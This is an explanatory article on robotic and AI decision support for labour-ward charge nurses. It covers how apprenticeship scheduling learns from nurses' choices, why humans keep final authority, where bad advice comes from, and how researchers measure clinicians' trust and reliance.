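# Trust and Reliance on Robotic Decision Support Among Clinicians Coordinating Patient Care

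## Coordinating patient care and the robots now in hospitals

Robotic decision support in hospitals uses a robot to recommend how a unit should deploy its staff, rooms and equipment. Decision-support systems recommend actions that a person then accepts, changes or rejects, and most run on screens. An embodied adviser is one that speaks or acts through a physical robot in the room. Researchers in robotics, nursing and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study the subject, and much of their work examines whether people follow the robot's good advice and reject its bad advice.

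The advice usually goes to the resource nurse, or charge nurse, who assigns staff, rooms and equipment on a unit during a shift. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the role on a labour ward. The resource nurse assigns each woman a nurse and a bed, which may be in triage (where staff first assess her), a labour room, an operating room, recovery, or the wards for women before and after birth. She also assigns the scrub technicians who assist at operations, calls in extra nurses, and can speed up, delay or cancel planned procedures when the ward is too busy. She works from a whiteboard that staff fill in by hand.

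### One busy hour

Gombolay and colleagues assume that a stressful shift involves about 20 patients, 10 nurses and 20 rooms, with something changing every ten minutes. The hour described next is fictional but follows that pace and real staffing rules.

At 2.00 a woman arrives unannounced and in labour. Two nurses could take her, one with no patients and one whose only patient is close to fully dilated. The resource nurse assigns her a triage bed and the nurse with no patients. At 2.10 the other nurse's patient starts to push. A labour nurse can generally manage two patients, but only one once that patient is pushing or in the operating room, so this nurse can now take nobody else. At 2.20 an obstetrician decides that a third woman needs a caesarean, which requires an operating room and a scrub technician. Her nurse goes in with her and has to leave a second patient behind. The nurse who took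 the 2.00 arrival takes that patient too, and now has as many patients as she can manage.

At 2.30 a woman arrives on time for a planned induction. Her induction requires oxytocin, and the *Staffing Standards Executive Summary* from AWHONN, the US association of women's health, obstetric and neonatal nurses, calls for one nurse for each woman receiving the drug. No nurse is free, so the resource nurse postpones the induction. At 2.40 surgeons finish an operation and their patient needs a recovery bed. Every recovery bed is full, though one holds a woman who could already have moved to the postnatal ward. A bed in triage is empty. At 2.50 another woman arrives in labour.

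Putting the surgical patient in triage at 2.40 solves the resource nurse's immediate problem, but Gombolay and colleagues use this move as an example of advice that is feasible but poor. It leaves no triage bed for the woman who arrives at 2.50. She sits in the waiting room unexamined, and if she needs an urgent caesarean, the staff learn of it late. Moving the recovered woman out first would have taken a few minutes and kept triage open.

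Some evidence links crowding in one part of a ward to delays in another. In *Association Between Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management*, Molina, Gombolay and colleagues (2018) asked 13 resource nurses at a Boston teaching hospital to run a computer simulation of their own ward. The nurses, who had a median of 13.5 years in the role, completed 17 simulated twelve-hour shifts between them. Each additional patient in the waiting room was associated with about 33 more minutes of waiting there and 14 more minutes between a request for a caesarean and the patient's arrival in the operating room. Each additional patient on the ward was associated with delays of about 9 minutes in assigning a nurse and 16 minutes in moving a woman out after birth. With more patients, the nurses were also more likely to send women in early labour to walk, which postpones the need for a bed.

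These are associations with crowding in a small simulation of one hospital, and some are imprecise. The 95% interval for the nurse-assignment delay, for example, runs from 0.2 to 17.7 minutes. Molina and colleagues also did not measure the effect of a single bad assignment. Still, real units report similar problems. In a survey of British maternity units, *Induction of labour care in the UK* (2024), 30 of 54 units said women whose induction was under way were "often" delayed in moving to the delivery suite, and four more said "always". *Common challenges managing bed and staff availability on labor and delivery units*, an analysis of 96 interviews with managers at 48 American units, found the same four difficulties at every unit: scheduling planned cases, tracking patients' progress, knowing which beds and staff were free, and adjusting both on the spot.

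Giving each nurse the same number of patients would not solve the problem, because patients differ in how much nursing they need, which nurses call acuity. For example, a woman who needs hourly checks, continuous monitoring of the baby's heart and several intravenous lines may take up all of one nurse's time (AWHONN, 2022). Newborns also need nursing time, but hospitals often leave healthy ones out of the patient count. Evidence from other kinds of ward weakly supports the link between workload and care. *Patient‐Count and Perceived Workload Associations With Missed Nursing Care*, a study of 16 Italian medical and surgical units, found that patient counts and nurses' ratings of their own workload, taken together, were associated with care left undone, though no single indicator remained significant after statistical correction.

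Many nurses become charge nurses without adequate preparation, according to research reviewed in *Impact of a charge nurse development program on nurses' confidence*. *They don't know what it's really like* quotes a charge nurse on a cardiac unit who described "scrambling to try to make an assignment" while also arranging staffing. Someone in that position might welcome a second opinion and might also accept a poor one.

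### Trust and reliance

It is important to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. The resource nurse meets both conditions, since she cannot know who will arrive next and her patients bear the consequences if the advice is wrong. Reliance is what she does with the advice. She may trust a system but ignore it because she has no time to consult it, or doubt a suggestion but accept it because the ward is full and she has no better option.

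Over-reliance means accepting bad advice, and under-reliance means rejecting good advice. Lee and See give examples of both from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators lost much of the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

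On a labour ward, any recommendation that the nurse simply accepts or rejects ends in one of four ways.

| | The nurse accepts | The nurse rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** (give the new patient to a nurse who has none) | Correct acceptance: the patient gets a nurse with time for her | Rejecting good advice (under-reliance): the patient waits, or goes to a busier nurse |
| **Bad advice** (give the new patient to a nurse who already has patients, while another has none) | Accepting bad advice (over-reliance): one nurse is overstretched while another is idle | Correct rejection: the nurse finds a better assignment herself |

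A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad, because a nurse who agrees to everything accepts both. Judging reliance is also harder on a working ward, where nobody marks the advice as good or bad. Experimenters know which is which because they produce the bad advice on purpose, but a resource nurse may not find out until the next patient arrives, if at all.

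Designers want clinicians to have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Suppose a robot is good at matching nurses to patients but poor at choosing rooms. A nurse with calibrated trust will accept its suggestions about staff fairly readily and check its suggestions about rooms against the whiteboard. A nurse who trusted every suggestion would make mistakes about rooms, but distrusting them all would mean losing useful advice about staff.

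Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deference to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. A nurse shows automation bias if a robot recommends a room that the whiteboard shows as occupied and she agrees without looking up. Over-reliance can also have other causes. A nurse might study the board carefully, misjudge it and accept the same bad advice, in which case a reminder to check would not have helped her.

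### Why the robot suggests and the nurse decides

Engineers use levels of automation to describe how much they hand over to a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At level 10 the computer decides and acts by itself. Gombolay and colleagues placed their labour-ward adviser within levels 4 to 6.

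Gombolay and colleagues base their case against a lower level on the robots that hospitals already had. Those robots could navigate corridors but could not recognise what patients needed, so a person had to assign and schedule each task. On a busy unit that person is the resource nurse, and every new robot adds to her work. A labour nurse, by contrast, will often see what a patient needs and do it without an order, and the resource nurse's job would hardly be possible otherwise. The researchers conclude that robots must also take some initiative if they are to save anyone time.

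Full autonomy has its own risks, since a robot that acts without oversight may make bad decisions. Gombolay and colleagues also cite decades of human-factors research showing that people who supervise a fully automatic system lose track of the situation and supervise it less well. If a machine had made all the assignments in the invented hour, the resource nurse might not know at 2.50 why triage was full, and she would have to work that out before she could fix the problem. More generally, Parasuraman and colleagues note that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

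The compromise is sensible, but levels 4 to 6 cover quite different arrangements. At levels 4 and 5, nothing happens until the nurse approves. At level 6, the system goes ahead unless she objects, and on a crowded ward she may fail to object only because she is busy with someone else. The labour-ward experiment used the stricter arrangement, in which participants had to press a button to accept or reject each suggestion. Even then, the design's safety depends on the nurse's willingness to reject suggestions, which is why over-reliance matters so much here.

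### Hospital robots in late 2026

Most robots now in hospitals carry things. The best-known American example is Moxi, a wheeled robot that fetches medicines, laboratory samples and supplies. Its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a second version in August and reports that Moxi operates in more than 25 US hospitals. Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits its Moxi robots (now three) with more than 40,000 deliveries and 16,000 hours of saved staff time. These figures, which imply 24 minutes saved per delivery, deserve some caution because they come from a customer quoted in a company announcement. According to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles has three Moxis and Rochester Regional Health in New York State has eight.

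Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) announced a robot named Stork that carries specimens to the laboratory at a women's hospital in Florida. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported that NEURA Robotics launched a healthcare unit on 30 September with a robot that moves empty beds. People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation* described more than 20 types of robot at the hospital, including machines that dispense drugs, package surgical instruments and assist in operations.

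A few robots talk with patients. In the Netherlands, the University of Twente and the hospital Medisch Spectrum Twente tested Furhat, a robot with a projected face that moves as it speaks. IO+'s *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (2026) reported that 21 patients with osteoarthritis, a joint disease, and seven healthcare professionals tried it as a source of medical information. Patients trusted its information, but not more than they trusted their own clinicians. The professionals thought it could help inform patients, but found that it put too much advice into one sentence. They also wanted people to make moral decisions. The trial used a physical robot in a hospital, but the robot advised patients rather than helping clinicians decide how to run a ward.

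A general search of news coverage up to late 2026 found no robot in service that advises staff on which nurse should take which patient, or which patient should get which room. The search was not exhaustive and could easily have missed a small trial. Software alone already does part of this job. AWHONN notes that Johns Hopkins, for example, uses its electronic records to predict how many nurses it will need. The closest example of a robot adviser on a working ward is a demonstration by Gombolay and colleagues, in which three users asked a robot ten questions over three hours. Seven of the exchanges succeeded, and the other three failed because of background noise.

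Hospitals are used to robots in their corridors but have not yet had to decide how far to trust a robot's advice. If they put a robot beside the whiteboard, its physical presence might make clinicians accept advice they should reject. This worry is reasonable, since people in several experiments complied more readily with a robot in the room than with the same robot on a screen. But those people were not clinicians making decisions in their own field. When Gombolay and colleagues tested nurses and doctors on a simulated labour ward, they found no significant difference in error rates between advice from a robot and advice from a computer.

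## How a robot works out whom to assign where

The robot and the computer in the labour-ward experiment gave advice from the same program. Gombolay and colleagues first wrote the resource nurse's job as a mathematical problem, but they judged it too hard to solve directly, so they trained the program to imitate experienced nurses. Training it this way largely determines what kinds of bad advice it can give.

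### The ward as a scheduling problem

The formulation treats each patient as a task made up of stages of labour that must happen in order. Nurses are workers with limited capacity, and rooms are resources that hold one patient at a time. A complete schedule specifies each patient's nurse and room in every period of the shift, when each stage starts and finishes, and whether a planned procedure goes ahead. The resource nurse can change an assignment partway through a stage.

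The ward's rules then become constraints that any schedule must satisfy. In slightly simplified notation, let G(n, p, t) be the effort that nurse n gives patient p during period t, and let C(n) be the most effort she can give at once. For every nurse and every period,

Σₚ G(n, p, t) ≤ C(n)

The total demand from a nurse's patients cannot exceed her capacity. Suppose her capacity is 2, a woman in ordinary labour needs 1, and a woman who is pushing needs 2. A nurse with one pushing patient then has no capacity left, which is why the nurse in the invented hour could take nobody else after 2.10.

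A similar constraint covers rooms. Let R(r, p, t) equal 1 if patient p is in room r during period t, and 0 if she is not. Then

Σₚ R(r, p, t) ≤ 1

so no room holds two patients at once. Time limits apply to each stage as well. If a stage starts at s and finishes at f, its length has to fall between a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

l ≤ f − s ≤ u

Nobody knows l and u exactly in advance. They depend on the woman's condition, such as how far her cervix has dilated, and on the nurse and room she gets. The formulation therefore treats them as random, along with the number and type of patients who arrive. A schedule that satisfies every constraint now may violate one ten minutes later.

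### Why the researchers did not solve it exactly

The usual exact method, branch and bound, searches through combinations of yes-or-no decisions and discards whole groups that cannot beat the best schedule so far. For the stressful shift described earlier (20 patients, 10 nurses and 20 rooms), Gombolay and colleagues assume three stages of labour per patient and 72 ten-minute periods. That gives 43,200 yes-or-no decisions about nurses, 86,400 about rooms and 20 about whether to go ahead with a patient's care. These allow 2^129,620 combinations, a number with about 39,000 digits. The paper gives two conflicting counts, both much larger because it multiplies the numbers of decisions instead of adding them. MIT News printed "21,000,000" possibilities, evidently 2^1,000,000 without its superscript.

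A problem with a huge number of combinations can still be solved, because good solvers never check most of them. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*, found that a standard solver quickly produced workable radiotherapy schedules once they split the problem into single days. A learned program can also give an exact solver a head start. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, did this for a naval missile-defence exercise and reached the best solution up to 9.5 times faster than the solver alone.

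The harder problem is that an exact solver needs an objective, a formula for scoring schedules, and nobody knows the resource nurse's formula. She might care about waiting times, evenly shared workloads and keeping a triage bed free, but the solver would also need to know how many minutes of waiting a free triage bed is worth. Earlier research cited by Gombolay and colleagues found that experts can name the facts they consider but have trouble explaining how they weigh them.

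The choice of weights can greatly affect the schedule. When Zhang and colleagues ran one solver on the same simulated patients with two sets of weights, 90% of treatments fell within the patient's preferred one-hour window with one set and 45% with the other. Describing preferences in words does not determine the exact weights. *ASTOR* (2026), a test of programs that turn written preferences into mathematics, includes nurse rosters in which staff requests originally had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The test replaces those numbers with phrases, and the programs have to infer suitable weights. Different numbers could keep the requests in the same order of importance but produce a different roster.

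Asking people to rank their preferences has also had limited success. PTIME, an assistant for arranging meetings, relied on extensive questionnaires, and users accepted only 60% of its suggestions after about a decade of work on it.

### Learning from nurses' choices

Apprenticeship scheduling learns directly from what experts do, without needing an explicit objective to optimize. The idea comes from web search, where a program can rank pages by repeatedly predicting which of two is more relevant. In scheduling, the program predicts which of two assignments a nurse would prefer.

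Suppose a woman arrives in labour and the resource nurse has three assignments to choose from. Each assignment combines a patient, a room and a nurse, and the program describes it with a list of numbers called features. The real program's features included the type of patient, the type of bed, whether the bed was occupied, and how many patients the nurse already had in various roles. This invented example uses just two features.

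| Option | Patients the nurse already has | Bed occupied (1 = yes) | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the resource nurse picks A, the program subtracts the features of each option she passed over from those of A. A minus B is (−1, 0), and the program labels this difference 1, for "preferred". It also stores the reverse, B minus A, which is (1, 0), with the label 0. A minus C gives (0, −1) with the label 1, and C minus A gives (0, 1) with the label 0. One choice therefore produces four training examples. The program stores no comparison between B and C, because the nurse's choice of A does not show which of them she would have taken next.

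The program uses many such choices to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the differences. The tree might end up with two rules: prefer the option with a free bed, and if both or neither have one, prefer the nurse with fewer patients.

To give advice, the program compares every option with every other and recommends the one that wins most often. If f(q, r) is 1 when the tree prefers option q to option r, and 0 otherwise, it picks the q with the largest total Σᵣ f(q, r). When the same three options come up on another shift, A beats both of the others and B beats C, so the program recommends A. (For the experiment, the researchers could get deliberately bad advice by picking the option with the fewest wins.)

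The tree compares only two options at a time, so it can learn from a shift with three free beds and then rank thirty. However, subtracting one option's features from the other's cancels any fact that is the same for both, such as the share of nurses who are idle. In their general account of the method, Gombolay and colleagues add such facts back separately, but the equations in the labour-ward paper omit this step. As written, those equations give the tree no direct way to learn that nurses choose differently when the whole ward is busy.

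Seven resource nurses supplied the training data by playing a computer simulation of their ward for two and a half hours in total. Gombolay and colleagues had spent a year designing the simulation with nurses, doctors and medical students, and they took arrival patterns and the progress of labour from medical textbooks and papers. The sessions covered 60 hours of simulated ward time and recorded more than 3,013 decisions, or about one every three seconds of play. The nurses were experts, but at that pace many of their choices must have been routine or very quick.

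A team of obstetricians and labour-ward staff reviewed what the program had learned. In the later experiment, nurses and doctors who had not supplied training data accepted about 90% of its good advice. The researchers point out that people can also accept bad advice.

### Trying it on a real ward

The program received perfect information about every bed and nurse in the simulation, but on the real ward it had to read the whiteboard. For their live demonstration, Gombolay and colleagues used Nao, a small humanoid robot with a camera. Software found the grid lines in the robot's photograph of the board and cut the image into cells, with a row for each room and a column for each kind of detail. One neural network read the numbers and another read the staff names. To train the second network, the team turned 28 handwritten alphabets into fonts and used them to generate images of the names.

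In a test before the demonstration, the system correctly identified about 83.7% of handwritten samples across 15 names. The paper also reports an "average accuracy" of 97.8%, but that figure comes from scoring each name as a separate yes-or-no question, where most of the correct answers are an easy "no", so the lower number is the better guide. If errors were independent, the system would misread at least one name on a ten-name board about five times in six. During the demonstration, the software only suggested entries, and a person confirmed them. The system also needed a list of staff names in advance, and someone had to copy out each patient's name when she arrived.

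To ask for advice, a user pressed a button on a laptop and spoke. The software turned the speech into text and compared it with a list of expected questions, such as where to move the patient in a given room. It chose the question that needed the fewest letter changes to match the text. If the details did not fit, for example because the text had a nurse's name where the question required a room number, it tried the next closest question. The program then ranked only the options relevant to that question, and the robot spoke the answer.

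The three users were a doctor, a resource nurse and a labour nurse. The seven exchanges that got past the background noise were successes only in the sense that the robot understood and answered. The researchers do not report whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it. The doctor thought the robot could spread work more evenly among nurses, and both nurses suggested using it for teaching. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together on a real ward, but ten questions are far too few to show how reliable they were.

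### Where bad advice comes from

The program treats whatever the nurses did as correct, so it risks copying their habits. It can cope with scattered mistakes. In Gombolay and colleagues' tests with a simulated expert, the program learned from 15 schedules in which the expert chose wrongly 20% of the time, and it still averaged at least 90% accuracy, both at picking the right task and at recognising when to wait. Those mistakes were random, so they tended to cancel out, but a habit shared by every nurse would not. The doctor in the live demonstration said that some hospitals give the next patient to a junior nurse while senior nurses keep only one. A program trained there, with seniority among its features, would learn to recommend the same.

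Nurses also have different habits. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) argues that experts develop their own rules of thumb, and that methods that treat all experts as one handle this variety badly. The labour-ward program learned one set of preferences from seven nurses, so some of its advice may have been a mix of their preferences that none of them would have chosen.

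One newer approach does without nurses' past choices altogether. Koduri (2025), in *NurseSchedRL*, argues that old assignments make poor training material because they reflect compromises and staff shortages. Koduri's program learns by trial and error in a simulation of home nursing, where a formula scores each assignment:

score = 2 + 5 × (matching skills) − 0.0005 × (distance) − 0.2 × (fatigue, from 0 to 1) + (bonus for keeping the same nurse)

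This removes the copied habits but brings back the problem of the unknown objective. One matching skill counts 25 times as much as the difference between a fresh nurse and an exhausted one, and the formula doesn't include how urgently the patient needs care. Koduri tested the program only on synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet that nurses would agree with these weights.

A program can also give bad advice because it lacks relevant facts. When the Boston researchers began testing their program with nurses, they did not know that only one room on the ward had heart-monitoring equipment. The program had no feature for this, so some of its advice was workable but worse for women with heart conditions. The researchers learned about the room from the nurses.

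Newer software can also miss information that matters to an assignment. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a review of 14 primary studies, found that hospitals and researchers mostly use machine learning to forecast demand and staffing needs, but some software chooses a nurse for the next patient. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes one such tool at the University of California, San Francisco, where charge nurses have used it for about two years in outpatient units that give drugs by drip. The tool shows its suggestions on a screen, and the charge nurse accepts or rejects each one. She might reject one because a patient has reacted badly to a drug and now needs more of a nurse's time, which the software could not have predicted. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports that nurses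 at the US hospital chain HCA complained that a scheduling tool ignored their preferences.

Missing facts can make a program look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared schedules from ChatGPT 5.4 with six weeks of real radiotherapy appointments. The hospital's schedule left average gaps of 466 minutes, while ChatGPT's left between 107 and 230, but the researchers caution that the human schedulers may have been working around constraints that were not in the data.

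A robot that misreads one name on the whiteboard could send a patient to a nurse who is already full. With a language model, nurses could ask questions and state rules in their own words instead of using a fixed list of questions, but their wording can then affect the answer. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 language models scheduling problems in plain English, including nurse rosters, without a solver or other tools. Rewording a problem without changing its meaning made the models less likely to produce a schedule that obeyed the rules, and reordering the rules had the clearest effect. Results also varied widely between sets of problems. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, produced valid rosters for 88.5% of the hardest problems in one collection and for none of the 18 hardest in another. Stronger models have come out since, and rostering nurses over days or weeks differs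 from placing the next patient, but a nurse would reasonably expect to get the same answer whatever order the rules are in.

The last problem arises when a ward differs from the training data. The seven nurses played a simulation of one Boston hospital, and 60 simulated hours may not include a rare emergency or a severe staff shortage. The program would still rank the options it had and recommend the top one, even if every option was poor.

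Language models do not need examples from a particular ward, which should help in unfamiliar conditions, but the evidence is mixed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on planning tasks with strict rules. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time. Models working step by step often acted without checking the current situation, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. With either method, the models recognised an impossible task less than 10% of the time. Such a system would probably suggest a bed even when the ward had no suitable one.

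Zhang and colleagues had much better results. ChatGPT met every fixed rule while scheduling 1,400 simulated patients over a year, and it caught all ten impossible requests. But the researchers had told it how to respond to such requests and had corrected its instructions over 40 simulated days of practice. Early versions left some patients out or followed a rule inconsistently unless the instructions repeated it. The tests also left out emergencies and machine breakdowns, and each schedule took about five minutes. That may be acceptable for planned radiotherapy, but it is a long time on a busy labour ward.

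One clear improvement in newer systems is a separate check for impossible advice. Koduri's program excludes any nurse who is unavailable or too far away before it chooses, and Zhang and colleagues used a conventional program to test every schedule against the fixed rules. The labour-ward program had no such check on its good advice and had to learn from examples that an occupied bed was a bad choice. In the three-option example, a check would always rule out C, the occupied bed. It would allow B, because giving the woman to the busier nurse breaks no rule, so the resource nurse would have to notice that another nurse was free.

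## How trust and reliance are measured among clinicians

A program can check its advice for broken rules, but clinicians have to catch poor advice that follows every rule. To study how often they do, researchers can ask clinicians how much they trust the system or record what they do with its advice, but both kinds of measure are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then average all 12.

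The average can hide mixed feelings. A nurse who gives every statement a 6 is both confident in the system and wary of it. Her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a nurse who has no opinion and marks the midpoint throughout. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that the trust and distrust statements form two separate but related groups. They still consider the overall average sound and suspect that the split may partly come from the reversed scoring.

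McGrath and colleagues ran four online studies in which about 900 American adults read short descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a diagnostic app, then answered a 12-statement questionnaire. Scores were much higher when the description showed the system working well (4.7 against 2.7 for the diagnostic app), and they predicted whether people said they would use the system. But the participants were not recruited as clinicians, and none of them used a real robot or any other real system. The researchers also produced a three-statement version covering confidence, reliability and trust. A nurse could answer it several times in a shift, which is hardly realistic with the full questionnaire.

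Researchers who study robots mostly measure trust with questionnaires after the task. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, points out that these questionnaires capture a single moment, that participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and that people report more trust in imagined situations than they show when something is at stake. Some questionnaires also mix trust with intended behaviour. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses advised by non-robotic AI, measured trust by averaging three items created for the study, including how likely the clinician was to act on the recommendation. It did, however, record acceptance separately.

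Trust in healthcare AI is usually measured by self-report. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only six used measures of calibration, such as whether people trusted the AI when it was right. High trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

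### Acceptance and changes of mind

An acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that a clinician accepts. It can overstate reliance, since she may accept a recommendation because she had already reached the same decision.

Rates of agreement with an AI can overstate its influence on clinicians, as *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees in Seoul diagnosed 100 ear images without help, then diagnosed the same images three months later with an AI's answers on the screen. The clinician's first diagnosis already matched the AI's in 801 of the 1,300 assessments. In the other 499, the second diagnosis matched it 395 times, or 79%. If the clinicians also kept the 801 diagnoses that already matched, they agreed with the AI 92% of the time in the second reading, but the AI can have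 changed their diagnosis in at most 30% of assessments. Even 30% may be too high, because people sometimes change their minds just from seeing an image again, and no comparison group did the second reading without AI.

For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from her own. When the two answers are the same, the measure is undefined. Applying the definition requires a record of what she would have done without advice, which makes it possible to separate these cases:

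| First choice | Advice | Final choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | Good | She kept her own good decision |
| Good | Bad | Bad | The advice led her into a mistake |
| Bad | Good | Good | The advice corrected her |
| Bad | Good | Bad | She rejected good advice and kept her mistake |
| Good | Good | Good | She already agreed |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | She already agreed, and both were wrong |

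Researchers often report two proportions from such a record. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, reports how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Without the initial answers, a nurse who gave up a good plan to follow bad advice looks the same as one who would have made the same mistake without it.

However, a nurse who has to write down her own plan first has already done some checking, so the experiment may make her look less prone to automation bias than she would be on a shift. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a first judgement, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

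With a control group, researchers can estimate reliance without asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice. Suppose 60% of nurses choose a certain room when they get no advice, and 80% of a similar group choose it when a system recommends it. The advice could have changed the minds of 40% and seems to have changed 20%, so about half of those who would have disagreed followed it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation for experiments that had no first judgements. The result is a group average, so it cannot show which individuals relied on the advice.

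Researchers still most often measure clinicians' actions by whether they agree with the advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Eighteen recorded what the clinicians did with the advice, and of these, eight measured agreement and seven measured changes of mind.

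### Weight of advice

Two of those seven used weight of advice, which suits decisions about amounts:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a resource nurse thinks she needs 8 nurses tonight, the system recommends 12 and she settles on 10, she has moved 2 of the 4 nurses toward the recommendation, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, doctors and nurses gave an average weight of 0.44 to an algorithm's advice and 0.31 to another clinician's.

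An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the clinicians adopted the advice and half ignored it. The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer, and it gives values below 0 or above 1 when people move away from the advice or overshoot it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI-assisted pathology, uses a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the change by that size plus the remaining distance from the advice. But if the nurse in the example moved away from the advice by cutting her estimate from 8 to 6, this variant would give 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.25, as if she had partly followed it.

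Neither version works for most of what a resource nurse decides, since there is no halfway point between two rooms.

### Response time, gaze and override logs

Response time alone may not show whether a clinician has checked the advice. A nurse who accepts advice within a second may be following it blindly, or the advice may be obviously right. In Yi and colleagues' study, clinicians took a median of 3 seconds per image both with and without AI, even though many of their diagnoses changed, so response time alone would have suggested that the AI made little difference.

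Eye-tracking, which records where someone looks, is fairly well developed in radiology but reflects trust only indirectly, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research. A nurse who agrees to a room without looking at the whiteboard probably has not checked it, but a glance does not prove that she has. Eye-tracking results are also hard to compare between a robot and a screen, since people may look at a robot simply because it moves and talks.

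Hospitals can collect override logs, which record the recommendations that clinicians reject, without disturbing anyone. These logs share the weaknesses of acceptance rates and usually don't record whether the advice was good. An override may mean that the nurse distrusts the system or that she has information the system lacks. Acceptance is ambiguous too. Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024), in *Whether to trust*, note that acceptance rates and weight of advice capture people's intentions, which they may not act on. A nurse might accept an assignment and then change it two minutes later because her colleague is stuck in the operating room.

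Logs also miss how clinicians respond when a system gives no alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If the system fails to flag a problem and the clinician also overlooks it, the incident is recorded as the clinician's oversight, with no mention of the system's part. They did not test this theoretical argument, and a ward that studied only overrides could not tell whether it was right.

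### Sensitivity and response bias

An acceptance rate combines how well a clinician tells good advice from bad with how readily she accepts advice of any kind. When researchers know which advice is good, they can use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

Let H be the share of good advice that she accepts and F the share of bad advice that she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Then

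d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is zero when a clinician accepts good and bad advice equally often, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is negative if she leans towards accepting advice and positive if she leans towards rejecting it. The two invented clinicians below differ mainly in bias.

| | Good advice accepted (H) | Bad advice accepted (F) | d′ | c |
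|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Clinician B | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

A and B tell good advice from bad almost equally well, but B accepts twice as much bad advice because she is more willing to accept advice in general. Showing her more information about each case may therefore do little, while a reminder to be stricter could bring her decisions close to A's.

Prior agreement can also distort d′. For example, a nurse deciding alone might choose the good option in 80% of cases and never choose the bad one. If she accepts all advice that matches her own choice and tosses a coin over the rest, she accepts 90% of the good advice and 50% of the bad. This gives a respectable d′ of 1.28, which comes entirely from her skill at making the decision herself, because she cannot tell good advice from bad when she disagrees with it.

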